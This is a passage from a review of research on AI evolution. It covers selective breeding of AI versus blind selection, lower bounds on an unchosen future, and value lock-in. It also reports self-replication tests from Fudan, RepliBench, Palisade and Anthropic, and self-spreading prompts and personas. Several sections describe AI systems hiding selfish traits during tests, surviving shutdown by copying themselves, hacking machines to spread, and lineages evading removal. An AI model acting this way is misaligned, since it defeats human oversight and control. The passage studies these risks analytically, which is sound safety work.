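In August 2026 Francis Heylighen gave this view a fuller biological basis in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A living thing has to keep repairing and feeding itself or it dies. Evolution has given animals internal preferences that stand in for natural selection, so that an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Hunger, fear and the urge to compete come from the constant danger of dying. A language model produces text for people, takes its goals from their requests and does nothing to keep itself going. Heylighen concluded that it lacks the motives to preserve itself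 or dominate others, and that developers should concentrate on getting it to apply human ethical values intelligently.

This explains well why a chatbot doesn't scheme between questions, but it is less convincing about agents that work on a goal for a long time. An agent with no fear of death may still avoid being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its task. This reasoning is known as instrumental convergence. Heylighen rejects it, arguing that no real computer could work through the vast number of possible consequences involved. People can't do that either, yet they often see that money and power would help them. Boudry and Friederich deliberately left instrumental convergence out of their paper, so even if the domestication argument fully refuted Hendrycks, it would not answer Christiano's worry.

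Chess may also make the separation look easier than it is. A chess program acts only on a board, and knowing about its owner would not help it win. An agent that runs a business has to understand people, money and the rules that constrain it, and it could use that understanding to get around those rules.

### What breeders can see

Domestication protects people only from traits that breeders notice. Müller and colleagues objected in their July 2026 PNAS reply that developers will have to judge complex AI by its outward behaviour. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a dog can't work out what the breeder is looking for and behave accordingly until it has bred, as a complex AI might.

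People are a closer comparison. Societies have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without eliminating them, and Hendrycks attributed this to people who behave well only when they might get caught.

Boudry and Friederich replied that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They added that for the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. To gauge the force of the second point, suppose that out of 1,000 systems, 890 are trustworthy, 100 are openly selfish and 10 are selfish but behave well when tested. A test that removes 90% of the openly selfish systems leaves 10 of them after one round and 1 after two. The concealers rise from 1 in 11 of the selfish systems to 10 in 11, but they are still about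 1% of the population.

Concealers overtake trustworthy systems only if they have another advantage. If their hidden trait made them 5% more successful with customers in each generation, they would equal the trustworthy systems after about 92 generations. Lo and Zhao put a generation at three months to a year, so this would take 23 to 92 years, which would give developers time to notice. Christiano's version wouldn't take decades, because training adjusts a system many times before its release.

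The charge of circularity is weaker, because the programs in Cicala and colleagues' experiment began as random bytes with no motives to hide, and some still evolved to detect a test. The programs copied themselves, so the experiment combined a breeder's test with blind selection, but developers who use evolutionary methods could create the same combination.

Müller and his co-authors said that deception already emerges from training. Boudry considered this only an appearance of deception. He argued that a language model has read many stories about liars and rogue machines, so it continues such a story when someone puts it in one, and gains nothing for itself by doing so. He added that companies retrain models that behave badly, which selects against the bad behaviour. His account of where the behaviour may come from is fair, but a company that acts on a false report from its AI suffers the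 same loss whatever the cause. Retraining also removes only the bad behaviour that the company has found.

### What buyers select for

Competition has sometimes made dangerous technology safer. Boudry and Friederich point to airlines, which advertise their safety records because passengers care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures that contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest sources of energy per unit produced, even counting its accidents.

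Airline passengers want planes to be safe because they fly on them, but a company that buys an AI to outwit its competitors or persuade voters may profit while other people bear the harm. Nuclear power had a similar problem, since most electricity customers lived far from a reactor, and its safety relied heavily on regulation. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate. Engineers can list the ways a reactor fails, such as a loss of coolant, but a system that does almost anything can be misused in too many ways to list.

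People outside the companies that develop AI models can also select their traits. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can copy and modify it. Müller and his co-authors thought this looked more like an ecosystem than a farm. Even if the original company selects for docility, social media platforms may select for the ability to keep people scrolling, and criminals may select for skill at breaking into computers.

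Boudry replied that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Medieval crops and dogs came from thousands of people making their own choices, and their varied tastes produced varied breeds, so he argued that a single dominant type of AI should be less likely. He compared platforms and criminals to tobacco companies, which designed addictive cigarettes for profit and caused harm through human intentions rather than blind evolution.

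This is right about who is to blame, but human values can still lose out to AIs that do exactly what their owners want, just as smokers died from tobacco that people had bred with full control. Varied tastes also protect less when the breeders have to compete. Someone who prefers a slow, affectionate dog can keep one however fast the neighbour's dog runs, but a company that prefers a scrupulous AI may go bankrupt if its rivals' AIs cheat successfully.

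There is evidence of pressure in the other direction. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are racing towards better alignment, with newer models scoring higher on tests of it. Customers want an assistant that follows instructions. But the scores reflect only what buyers or developers can test, and an AI that obeys its owner perfectly may still harm other people.

Some selection also happens without anyone wanting a particular trait. Darwin called it unconscious selection when people kept their favourite animals and changed the breed without planning to. Hendrycks's AI that is hard to switch off could spread this way, because each company would keep it to avoid disruption, even though none had asked for an AI that was hard to switch off. This seems the most plausible way for AI to drift away from human wishes while people still approve every copy.

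### How escaped lineages behave

An AI trained to be helpful might remain helpful for some time after it escaped and began copying itself. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed out that feral dogs, which unlike wolves descend from animals that people bred, still wag their tails and are more likely to lick a person than to bite.

How long helpfulness lasted would depend on how much of a disadvantage it was. As with the music lovers, even a 1% disadvantage could make helpful AIs rare within 15 months if they copied themselves daily, while the same change in feral dogs would take many centuries. Docile AIs might also do well in the wild if people sheltered them and hunted the others.

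Hunting down copies favours those that can evade removal unless it deletes every one, a drawback that Müller and his co-authors compared to antibiotic resistance. Suppose a million copies are loose and 100 of them are better at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the hiders, and the survivors then multiply at the same rate until there are a million again. The hiders' share rises from 0.01% to 0.5% after the first clean-up, 20% after the second and 93% after the third.

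Boudry accepted this and thought a release would probably happen eventually, by accident or through malice. He expected a long arms race but no catastrophe. Computer viruses have circulated since the 1980s, and some alter their own code to avoid detection, but defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. People would also have tame AIs to hunt the feral ones. In his view, only an AI that improved itself too fast for anyone to respond could threaten human survival.

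Experience with computer viruses is evidence that defenders can cope with self-copying software. But random changes usually break a virus, as Farmer and Belin noted, whereas an AI might rewrite its own code and test the result. Boudry himself mentions an exception to the comparison with parasites, which is that human hunters drove several large animal species to extinction. He thought feral AIs would do less damage because they would face capable tame ones. Human safety would then depend on the tame AIs staying loyal and at least as capable as the feral ones, which again raises the problem of what breeders can see.

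Another reader told Boudry about a 2026 incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A single escape is not evolution, however. To start an ecosystem, such agents would have to leave lasting copies that met Lewontin's conditions.

The two sides are closer on policy. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delaying affordable measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that caution can also kill, and cites the tens of thousands of cases of stunted growth and blindness that he blames on opposition to Golden Rice, a crop engineered to supply vitamin A. He nonetheless supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. Such a ban would sacrifice far fewer benefits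 than a general halt to AI.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem is of little use to regulators until someone can measure it. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that covers both a model's own abilities and the whole system around it. A model that is harmless on its own could count as an evolvability risk if the software around it lets it make altered copies, keep the successful ones and pay for the computers they run on.

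## Whether an unchosen future is the default, 2022 to 2025

Both sides of the dispute over AI evolution support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but a ban would work only if competing countries kept to it. In 2023 Assadi asked whether anything could permanently hold back this kind of competition. He argued that without very confident beliefs about politics or military technology, nobody can rule out that the world will drift somewhere unwanted unless someone prevents it, though he did not claim that it will.

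### What counts as an unchosen future

Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost none of the previously dominant actors would have chosen in advance. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, he said he expected the inhabitants of almost any future to find it reasonable. Digital minds that had evolved to love work, for example, might be quite content with their world. A compromise that leaves every party half satisfied doesn't count as evolutionary, since the parties agreed to it.

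Assadi's main historical example is farmers displacing foragers. Nobody in the Stone Age could have decided for the whole world whether this should happen, because people couldn't coordinate on that scale. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi thinks "mistake" is the wrong word for something nobody chose. Early farmers left no written accounts, and he told Hear This Idea only that the account is plausible, though some people think ancient DNA supports it. If it is right, competition has transformed human life against people's wishes at least once.

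Modern societies, by contrast, seem to have some freedom to keep practices that don't make them more competitive. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it might make them richer. Constitutions and religions last for centuries without giving their followers any obvious advantage. Assadi offers two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. First, economies may not outgrow populations forever. The laws of nature limit how efficiently anyone can grow food or run a computer, so growth from better technology must eventually slow, and a population that kept growing would then return to a Malthusian state. Second, technology now changes too fast for the institutions best suited to it to spread everywhere. If it stopped changing, the most competitive practices would have time to take over, and might then stay in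 place indefinitely.

Competition could also change what the competitors want. If it then ended, people or digital minds could choose their future, but they would be choosing with values that competition had already altered.

### What could interrupt the competition

Bostrom thought only a singleton could control evolution. Assadi argues that any one of three conditions might be enough: a world government, strong coordination among separate powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that a group can safely ignore its competitors. Bostrom's singleton covers world government and the strongest kinds of coordination, but not a defensive advantage, which requires no agreement.

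A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but lead to a future nobody wants. Bands gave way to cities, cities to empires, and empires to a global economy with one or a few superpowers, so a single world state could be next. But no state has ever ruled the world. Elites might gradually hand power to global organisations, though these have little force of their own today. The International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is trying to build a bomb, but it can't make the country stop. A new religion or ideology might do more to unite the world. Someone in 600 trying to predict which state would control the Middle East and North Africa would have compared the Byzantines with the Persians and missed the rise of Islam.

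Conquest is the other route. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%. Assadi suggests that a similar burst of growth could take a country from 15%, roughly the share of China or the United States, to 95%. But Britain outgrew the rest of the world by a factor of about 17.5, which would take a country from 15% to only about 76%. Even that might be enough for conquest, unless the other countries had nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its bombs and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Several countries' economies might also speed up together, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

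Coordination without a ruler has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, worried about overfishing, so they limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. Each fisher drew lots for a starting spot and moved one spot along every day. They policed the system themselves. Countries have coordinated in a similar way on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

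Agreements about power are harder, partly because states hide their strength and partly because they can't bind themselves to keep their promises. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid the deaths of a war. But the new land would make the stronger country even stronger, and it might then demand the rest. Assadi considers remedies such as large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty, and "treaty bots", machines that rivals build together to enforce their agreement.

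Rivals would have to trust these machines, and a 2015 programming contest showed how hard that could be. Contestants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that looked innocent but secretly accepted fakes. The winner's program changed how much data it compared, so an object with very little fissile material could pass as a warhead. A country could have used it to dismantle fakes and keep its weapons. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing each other their code, but Assadi replies that a neural network may be no easier for an AI to read than a brain is for us.

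Agreement would also be easier if people came to want the same things. Better evidence might settle disputes that look moral but are about facts. Wealth might help too, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person, which makes fighting for it less attractive. Assadi notes that this effect depends on present human psychology, which could change. Competition could change it, since agents who never felt they had enough would keep accumulating when others stopped.

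Assadi cites the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as evidence that defence can protect an uncompetitive way of life. The islanders kept foraging long after farmers had taken the continents, because farmers could not reach them. The distances between stars might protect future groups in the same way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another. Shulman's patient colonisers would depend on this kind of safety. Assadi leaves open whether technology will eventually favour defence. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how choices made this century could shape the far future, the philosopher William MacAskill notes that castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers learned to overcome them, but he thinks star systems might remain defensible indefinitely.

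### The lower bound

Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no numbers. If the three probabilities were, purely for illustration, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their product would be 0.21. This assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses control to AI before competition can run its course. If there is a 20% chance that either happens, the bound falls to 0.21 × 0.8, or about 0.17.

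| No world government | No strong coordination, given that | No strong defence, given both | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.024 | 1% |
| 0.215 | 0.215 | 0.215 | 1% |

For the bound to drop below 1%, someone who accepts the first two illustrative numbers must be almost 98% sure that defence will be strong enough. Someone who spreads the confidence evenly must be about 79% sure of each of three things: a world government, strong coordination if there is no world government, and a strong defence if there is neither. These beliefs are demanding, but less extreme than near-certainty about any one of them.

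If attack were easy, one power would probably have conquered the others, so the absence of a world government is some evidence that defence is strong. Someone who thought a strong defensive advantage had even odds in general could reasonably give it better odds in a world that had stayed divided.

Other considerations raise the bound. A world government that ruled for a million years and then broke apart would have covered well under 1% of the time the Earth will remain habitable, so the relevant probability is that no lasting government forms. The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem returns whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Even people with full control might not know enough to choose well, because the effects of a decision over millions of years may be impossible to foresee.

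The bound's weak point is its assumption that an evolutionary future is certain once all three safeguards are missing. Hanson's blog post *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* suggests one way that people might steer the world without them. He once thought that global changes of direction would require a world government, but he now sees policies converging without one because the elites who make them share a single world culture. Assadi notes the same convergence, citing different countries' similar rules on human cloning, but treats it as a possible path to world government. Shared culture could also count as a form of coordination, which would leave the list of safeguards complete. In either case, it has mostly kept policies aligned where a country gains little by deviating. Few countries would lose a war or a market by banning cloning, but a country that refused to use self-copying workers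 might lose both.

Competition could also be too weak to matter. A disadvantage as small as the music lovers' takes hundreds of generations to make them rare, and a change in technology might remove it long before then. Or competition might favour something people would have wanted anyway. If, for these reasons, a world without the three safeguards has only an even chance of ending up in a future almost no one would have chosen, the illustrative 17% falls to about 8%.

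Assadi can avoid some of this discount. He told Hear This Idea that he was mainly interested in whether anyone is able to choose the outcome, and less in whether people would have chosen it. On that reading, even a lucky result counts as evolutionary, because nobody could have chosen it. This makes the bound easier to defend but gives less reason for alarm, since a future that no one chose could still be good.

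### Locking in values with AI

No human institution has lasted anywhere near a million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could change this, because it can use error correction to preserve complicated goals almost exactly. Forethought's essay describes how a dominant country, company or alliance might use this to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AI system to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it, then put the system in charge of the police and the army. The original version, stored in several places, would periodically check that working copies had not drifted. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever judges disagreed about the American constitution.

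Two rival countries could do the same with a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle once researchers can read an AI system's goals from its internal workings. Assadi is less sure that technology will favour openness over deception, and the warhead contest supports his caution.

AI would also remove other causes of change. Rulers die and their successors disagree with them, but a digital ruler need not die. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind into a computer and filling the Politburo and the army with further copies. Parents can't decide what their children will believe, but the builders of digital minds could choose those minds' preferences, so the subjects of such a regime might never rebel because they had been designed to love it.

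The first rulers also wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. A government that could stay in power for ten years might use that time to find a way to stay for twenty more, and then use those twenty years to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to reduce the variance in how valuable the future might be by about a third, mostly in ways other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

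If he is right, somebody will probably stop the competition, so endless drift is not the default. That conclusion depends heavily on how fast and how unevenly AI improves. He expects AI to speed up its own development so sharply that a small lead becomes a decisive one. If several powers instead advanced together and could not verify each other's promises, they would still be competing.

AI enforcement also doesn't add a fourth item to Assadi's list, because a country that fixed its own values would keep its share of the future only if it ruled the world, had reliable treaties or could defend itself. AI makes governments and treaties more durable, so anyone who had doubted that they could last should lower the first two of Assadi's probabilities. But AI enforcement preserves whatever values its makers hold when they switch it on, including any that decades of competition have already changed.

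A chosen future might also preserve the values of very few people. Assadi counts a future as chosen if some group of humans decided what goals to give the AI systems. The group doesn't have to be large or kind, so an immortal dictator's plan for the galaxy would count.

### What a cure could cost

The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the existential risk that an evolutionary future might pose. Bostrom defines existential risks to include anything that would permanently and drastically reduce humanity's potential, so a future with eroded values could qualify even if it contained more good than bad. Assadi argues that it might qualify because the best possible future could be many times better than a merely good one, and competition is very unlikely to produce anything close to the best, since it selects for fitness, which only partly overlaps with goodness.

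Assadi and MacAskill later questioned how much it matters whether a loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises their case against Bostrom's rule that people trying to improve the long-term future should focus on preventing existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly every future is either close to the best or close to worthless. But different groups may end up with different shares of outer space and use them more or less well, so the future's total value could fall anywhere in between. Competition might then erode a tenth of that value, or half, and preventing even the smaller loss could be worth a great deal.

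The same reasoning applies to remedies. In one example, a world government would eliminate a 1% risk of extinction but lock in authoritarian rule, making every surviving future 5% worse. The expected value is 99% of its potential without the government and 95% with it, so the government would do more harm than good.

A similar calculation applies to value erosion. If an evolutionary future has an illustrative 21% chance among worlds where humanity survives and keeps control, and would lose half its value, the expected loss is 10.5%. A world government that was certain to prevent it would still do more harm than good in expectation if it had more than a 10.5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed all of that value. The acceptable chance would be lower if the tyranny could be worse than an empty universe.

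Caplan has argued that a global tyranny would be unusually stable. In a passage Assadi quotes, he observes that its rulers would never see a better-run country next door, and that their economy could stagnate without falling behind anyone else's. Stagnation might even help them, because it is easier to forbid all change than to work out which changes are dangerous. Hanson worries instead that a world government without competitors might slowly decay, as old firms and software systems often do. Forethought's essay adds that someone who becomes a global dictator is more likely than most people to be sadistic or psychopathic, and would never have to listen to an opposing argument.

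The danger may also arise without anyone campaigning for a world state. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build AI as capable as people soon built something far more capable. The project might be able to disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from catching up, in which case whoever governed it would govern the world. The note tentatively suggests that several democratic governments should run the project together, so that if one became authoritarian the others could resist it. It also suggests giving outsiders a large share of the benefits and believable promises that the project will respect their sovereignty, since they might otherwise attack it or steal the technology.

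If each person in the coalition had a vote and digital citizens counted as people, the country that copied its citizens fastest would take control. To prevent this, the note proposes giving each country a fixed voting share, weighted so that small countries don't have outsized power. The note acknowledges that these shares could become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

The note also recommends making the arrangement temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate after a set number of years, when AI advisers could help design a better one. A time limit reduces the damage from a bad first design. But MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity applies to interim governments too, since a government with sole control of the most powerful technology in the world for ten years could become strong enough to avoid renegotiating. Assadi suggests that agreements among separate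 powers may be a more promising goal than a world government. If each member remains strong enough to leave, no one can turn the agreement into a tyranny, although any member can also restart the competition.

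## Tests of whether AI systems can copy themselves, 2024 to 2026

A treaty against self-replicating agents is urgent only if such agents are possible. Companies already run more copies of AI systems when customers pay for them. Between 2024 and 2026, four groups of researchers tested how far AI systems could get in copying themselves. The results improved quickly, but in every test people supplied something that an agent outside human control would have to find for itself.

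### Copying on request

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) counted a replication as successful if an AI system created a second one that could do everything the first could, ran separately from it and stayed running. Like the original, the copy needed both a language model and an agent program that turned the model's output into commands for the computer.

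The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba, both small enough to run on the university's own machines. An agent built on OpenAI's best model would not have worked for this test, because its copy would still depend on OpenAI's server and would stop when OpenAI switched that off. The researchers told each system to replicate itself, left it alone, and restored the computer to its original state after each trial. Alibaba's model succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's in five of ten. Neither model refused, and a successful run could take more than 30 steps.

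Some of the failures were basic. In three trials, the system built on Meta's model failed to find a way to replicate. It sometimes overlooked that a copy needs its own running language model, and started a dummy program instead. In another failed trial, a system shut down its own language model while trying to clear a possible conflict between programs.

Pan and colleagues also tested two scenarios that they saw as steps towards an uncontrolled population of AIs. In the first, they added code that responded to a shutdown signal by ordering the system to copy itself first, and the copy survived the shutdown. In the second, they told a system to copy itself and pass the same order to the copy, and it did so. A person wrote the order in both cases, so the results are evidence that a system can carry out such an order, but not that it would do so unprompted.

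The test setup also made the task easier. The system's files were in the folder where it started work. The computer had eight data-centre chips, enough to run the original and the copy at the same time, and nobody was trying to stop the system.

In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute identified four problems an AI system would have to solve to escape and copy itself: obtaining resources such as money and computing power, getting the model's weights out of its developer's storage, setting up a copy on a new computer, and keeping it running there for a long time. Their test, *RepliBench*, has 86 tasks in 20 families. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many parts of the process and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

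A system can succeed at most of the parts and still fail overall. If it had an 80% chance at each of the four and got one try at each, it would complete all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If its chance of keeping a copy running were only 5%, that figure would fall below 3%. Retries would help, though a system that someone has noticed may not get any. The Fudan and British results are therefore compatible, since the Fudan systems had to do little more than the third part.

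### Breaking into other machines

In a May 2026 test by Palisade Research, a security research lab, agents also had to break into another computer on a test network. They then had to install a language model there, along with a copy of their own software and instructions, and start it running. Some of the new copies did the same on a third machine, forming chains. Min (2026), in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, reported the work as the first known demonstration of its kind.

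| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | Qwen | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Qwen | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (Alibaba) | Itself | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | Itself | 6–19% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes the trend as a rise from 6% to 81% in one year. Agents quickly got better at breaking into computers and installing software, but the 81% is not a rate of self-copying. Anthropic does not publish the weights of Opus 4.6, so the agent installed a Qwen model, which anyone can download, instead of a copy of itself. Any spread from that machine to the next then depends on Qwen's abilities. At a success rate of 33%, an agent needs about three targets on average to make one copy, and a line of agents that found fewer would die out.

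The two Qwen results may matter more in the long run. The newer model did better than the older one, even though it has less than a quarter as many parameters (individual weights) and ran on a single data-centre chip. Smaller models fit on more machines, so each improvement of this kind also gives copies more places to run.

Palisade's conditions favoured the agents. According to Live in the Future, each target ran software with a weakness that a competent administrator would have fixed, and had a chip capable of running the model. Palisade told the agents to replicate, and the surrounding software approved their commands without human review. A rogue agent would have to find suitable machines for itself. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also describes an argument from a September 2025 study that the ability to make a copy does not alone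 make an agent dangerous, and that its goals, independence, persistence and access to tools and networks matter far more. That seems right about any single agent, but it is less reassuring about a large number of them, because one person with bad intentions can supply the goal.

### Household devices

In October 2026, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that, within months, a small model might be able to copy itself using cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Few household devices contain a data-centre chip, so needing one should limit where copies could go.

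The researchers tested the parts separately. In the first test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get another small model running on unfamiliar hardware, a task human programmers often struggle with for hours. It succeeded on eight of the nine types of hardware. Ordinary malicious software can't do this, because it works only on systems its author prepared for.

The second test examined whether cheap devices had the capacity to run a large model. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that no single television box had enough memory for a model with 26 billion parameters, so the researchers split one across 15 boxes that cost about $55 each. It ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a reply of a thousand tokens would take about 43 minutes. The researchers did the splitting themselves, according to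 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work. The same report gives their estimate for a network of two million hijacked devices, a size that one real criminal network has exceeded. Such a network could run about 133,000 copies at once, which would be hard to remove, but their combined output would only match that of about 40 top data-centre chips.

The third test combined the steps. The researchers connected eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices, cut them off from the internet, and put a self-spreading AI program on one. GLM-5.2, a large model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only downloadable model they tested that completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

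Here too, GLM-5.2 did not copy itself. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the model ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. GLM-5.2 installed a much smaller model on them. The devices also required no login, so Zhou and Freeman called the result an upper bound on real-world success. They wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator", as quoted in Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026).

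Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the operating system Rocky Linux, thought even this conceded too little. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told the programs to spread and given them the access to do it, and that the experiment was "engineered to succeed". Kurtzer is right that this test involved no hacking and gave no sign that a model would try to spread without being told to. His objection is weaker against the forecast, because Palisade's agents did break into machines. But those machines had planted weaknesses and powerful chips, so the two results together don't show that an AI program could copy itself across ovens.

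The forecast is that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. Zhou and Freeman called this a rough estimate. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 on a simplified test would still have much more to do on real devices. Saxton gave a model with a billion parameters, small enough for a home computer with 4 GB of memory, a list of three devices it could control. The model then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

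### Whether the copies evolve

Evolution requires copying and inherited differences that affect which copies survive, so these success rates don't measure it. The Fudan team wanted copies with the same functions as the original and wiped the computer after each trial, so no line of copies lasted long enough to change. Palisade's replicas carried the same instructions from machine to machine.

Anthropic's researchers came closer in a further experiment. When a small model got stuck setting up software on an unfamiliar device, they started a fresh copy and gave it the previous copy's notes, including the errors it had met and the fixes it had tried. The first generation succeeded 45% of the time. Over six generations, with no change to the model's weights, later copies succeeded between 61% and 84% of the time. 华尔街见闻 reports that advice from a much stronger model did not help because the small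 model did not know what to ask.

These notes are inherited differences that affect whether a copy gets established. Suppose two lineages start at the same size and every agent tries the same number of devices, but only one lineage carries the notes. If its success rate were 84% and its rival's 45%, it would leave 1.87 times as many copies per generation and be about 42 times as large after six generations. If its rate were 61%, it would be about six times as large. This selection would be much stronger than selection against the music lovers, whose disadvantage was only 1%.

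But the researchers did not run such a contest. They started each new generation themselves, regardless of how well the previous one had done, and no lineage died out because its notes were worse. The model learned across generations, as Farmer and Belin had expected artificial organisms to do, but without selection between lineages. In the terms of Müller and colleagues, this was still a breeder scenario. A small change could turn it into the other scenario, though, because a program that spread by itself and kept notes would compete with its own relatives for the same devices.

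The effect of such competition on the agents' values is harder to predict. Notes about installing software contain no values, and the experiment did not reward or punish models for being honest or kind. If the weights stayed the same, every copy would have the original model's character, and only the notes would change. But the notes could come to include advice on how to treat the devices' owners, and an agent that followed bad advice would behave badly even though its weights had not changed.

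### Prompts and personas

Text can also multiply without anyone copying a model. In *Self-Replicating Prompts for Large Language Models*, Stenzel, Zorn and colleagues set up language models to communicate only with themselves or with one another. They saw that self-replicating prompts naturally tended to evolve. Such a prompt causes any model that receives it to answer with something close to the same prompt. The text is the replicator, and the model copies it, as the enzyme copied Spiegelman's RNA.

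People have helped spread such texts. In 2025 a wave of chatbot characters known as "spiral" personas spread from user to user without anyone having to break into a system or move a file of model weights. A persona would persuade its user to share a prompt, and others who ran that prompt on the same model got a similar character.

A persona meets Lewontin's conditions more easily than a model does. Its description may be a page long, while the weights of even a small model take up gigabytes. Each user can reword it, the next user inherits the new wording, and versions that get more people to share them spread further. This is probably the closest thing to evolution among AI agents that researchers have seen outside a laboratory, but an account of which personas spread doesn't measure how much any particular difference helped.

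The spread of text is also easier to stop. A persona needs a model to run on, and if that model belongs to a company, the company can block the prompt, retrain the model or withdraw it. A prompt that produces a character in one model may get a refusal from its successor. A persona that moved to downloaded models would escape this control, but it would still need somebody's hardware, and an agent that had to obtain its own hardware would again face the problems *RepliBench* lists.

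### Growth against removal

Zhou and Freeman expected a replicator made of small models to take days to double in number. If the doubling time were four days, one infected device would become about two million after 21 doublings, or 12 weeks. Defenders would have time to respond, and how fast they removed copies would matter as much as how fast the copies spread.

Suppose the population doubles every T days when left alone, and defenders remove a fraction d of the copies each day. Each day the number of copies is multiplied by

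2^(1/T) × (1 − d)

With a doubling time of four days, the first term is about 1.19, so the population shrinks if defenders remove more than about 16% of it a day. The table starts with 1,000 copies.

| Removed each day | Copies after 30 days |
|---|---|
| None | 181,000 |
| 10% | 7,700 |
| 16% | 970 |
| 20% | 220 |
| 30% | 4 |

If the copies doubled every two days, defenders would have to remove 29% of them a day. If they doubled once a week, defenders would have to remove 9% a day. Epidemiologists express the same condition by saying that an outbreak dies out when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. Defenders can therefore also stop an outbreak by making devices harder to infect. 华尔街见闻 mentions a British law against weak default passwords, and notes that a network operator can easily spot a television box that suddenly starts sending gigabytes of data.

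A falling total can hide the problem that Müller and colleagues compared to antibiotic resistance. Suppose defenders remove 20% of ordinary copies a day, but 10 of the first 1,010 copies have an inherited difference that makes them harder to find, so only 10% of those are removed each day. The total falls to about 280 in a little over five weeks, so the clean-up appears to be working, but then the total starts to rise. The harder-to-find copies outnumber the rest after about 39 days, and by day 100 there are nearly 9,000 of them.

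The variant keeps growing only if the defence stays the same, and computer security usually changes. Defenders who noticed the variant after two weeks would face about 26 copies of it, and could stop its growth by raising its removal rate from 10% to 16% a day. They would have to look for it while the total number of copies was still falling.

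## Loss of human economic and political weight, 2025 to 2026

Even if no AI system escapes, companies and governments might keep replacing people with copies of AI systems until people have little influence left. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system sought power. They thought it could plausibly end in human extinction.

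### Why institutions have needed people

Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and they apply the word to economies and governments as well as AI. They consider today's institutions fairly well aligned. People steer institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work, taxes and consent, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

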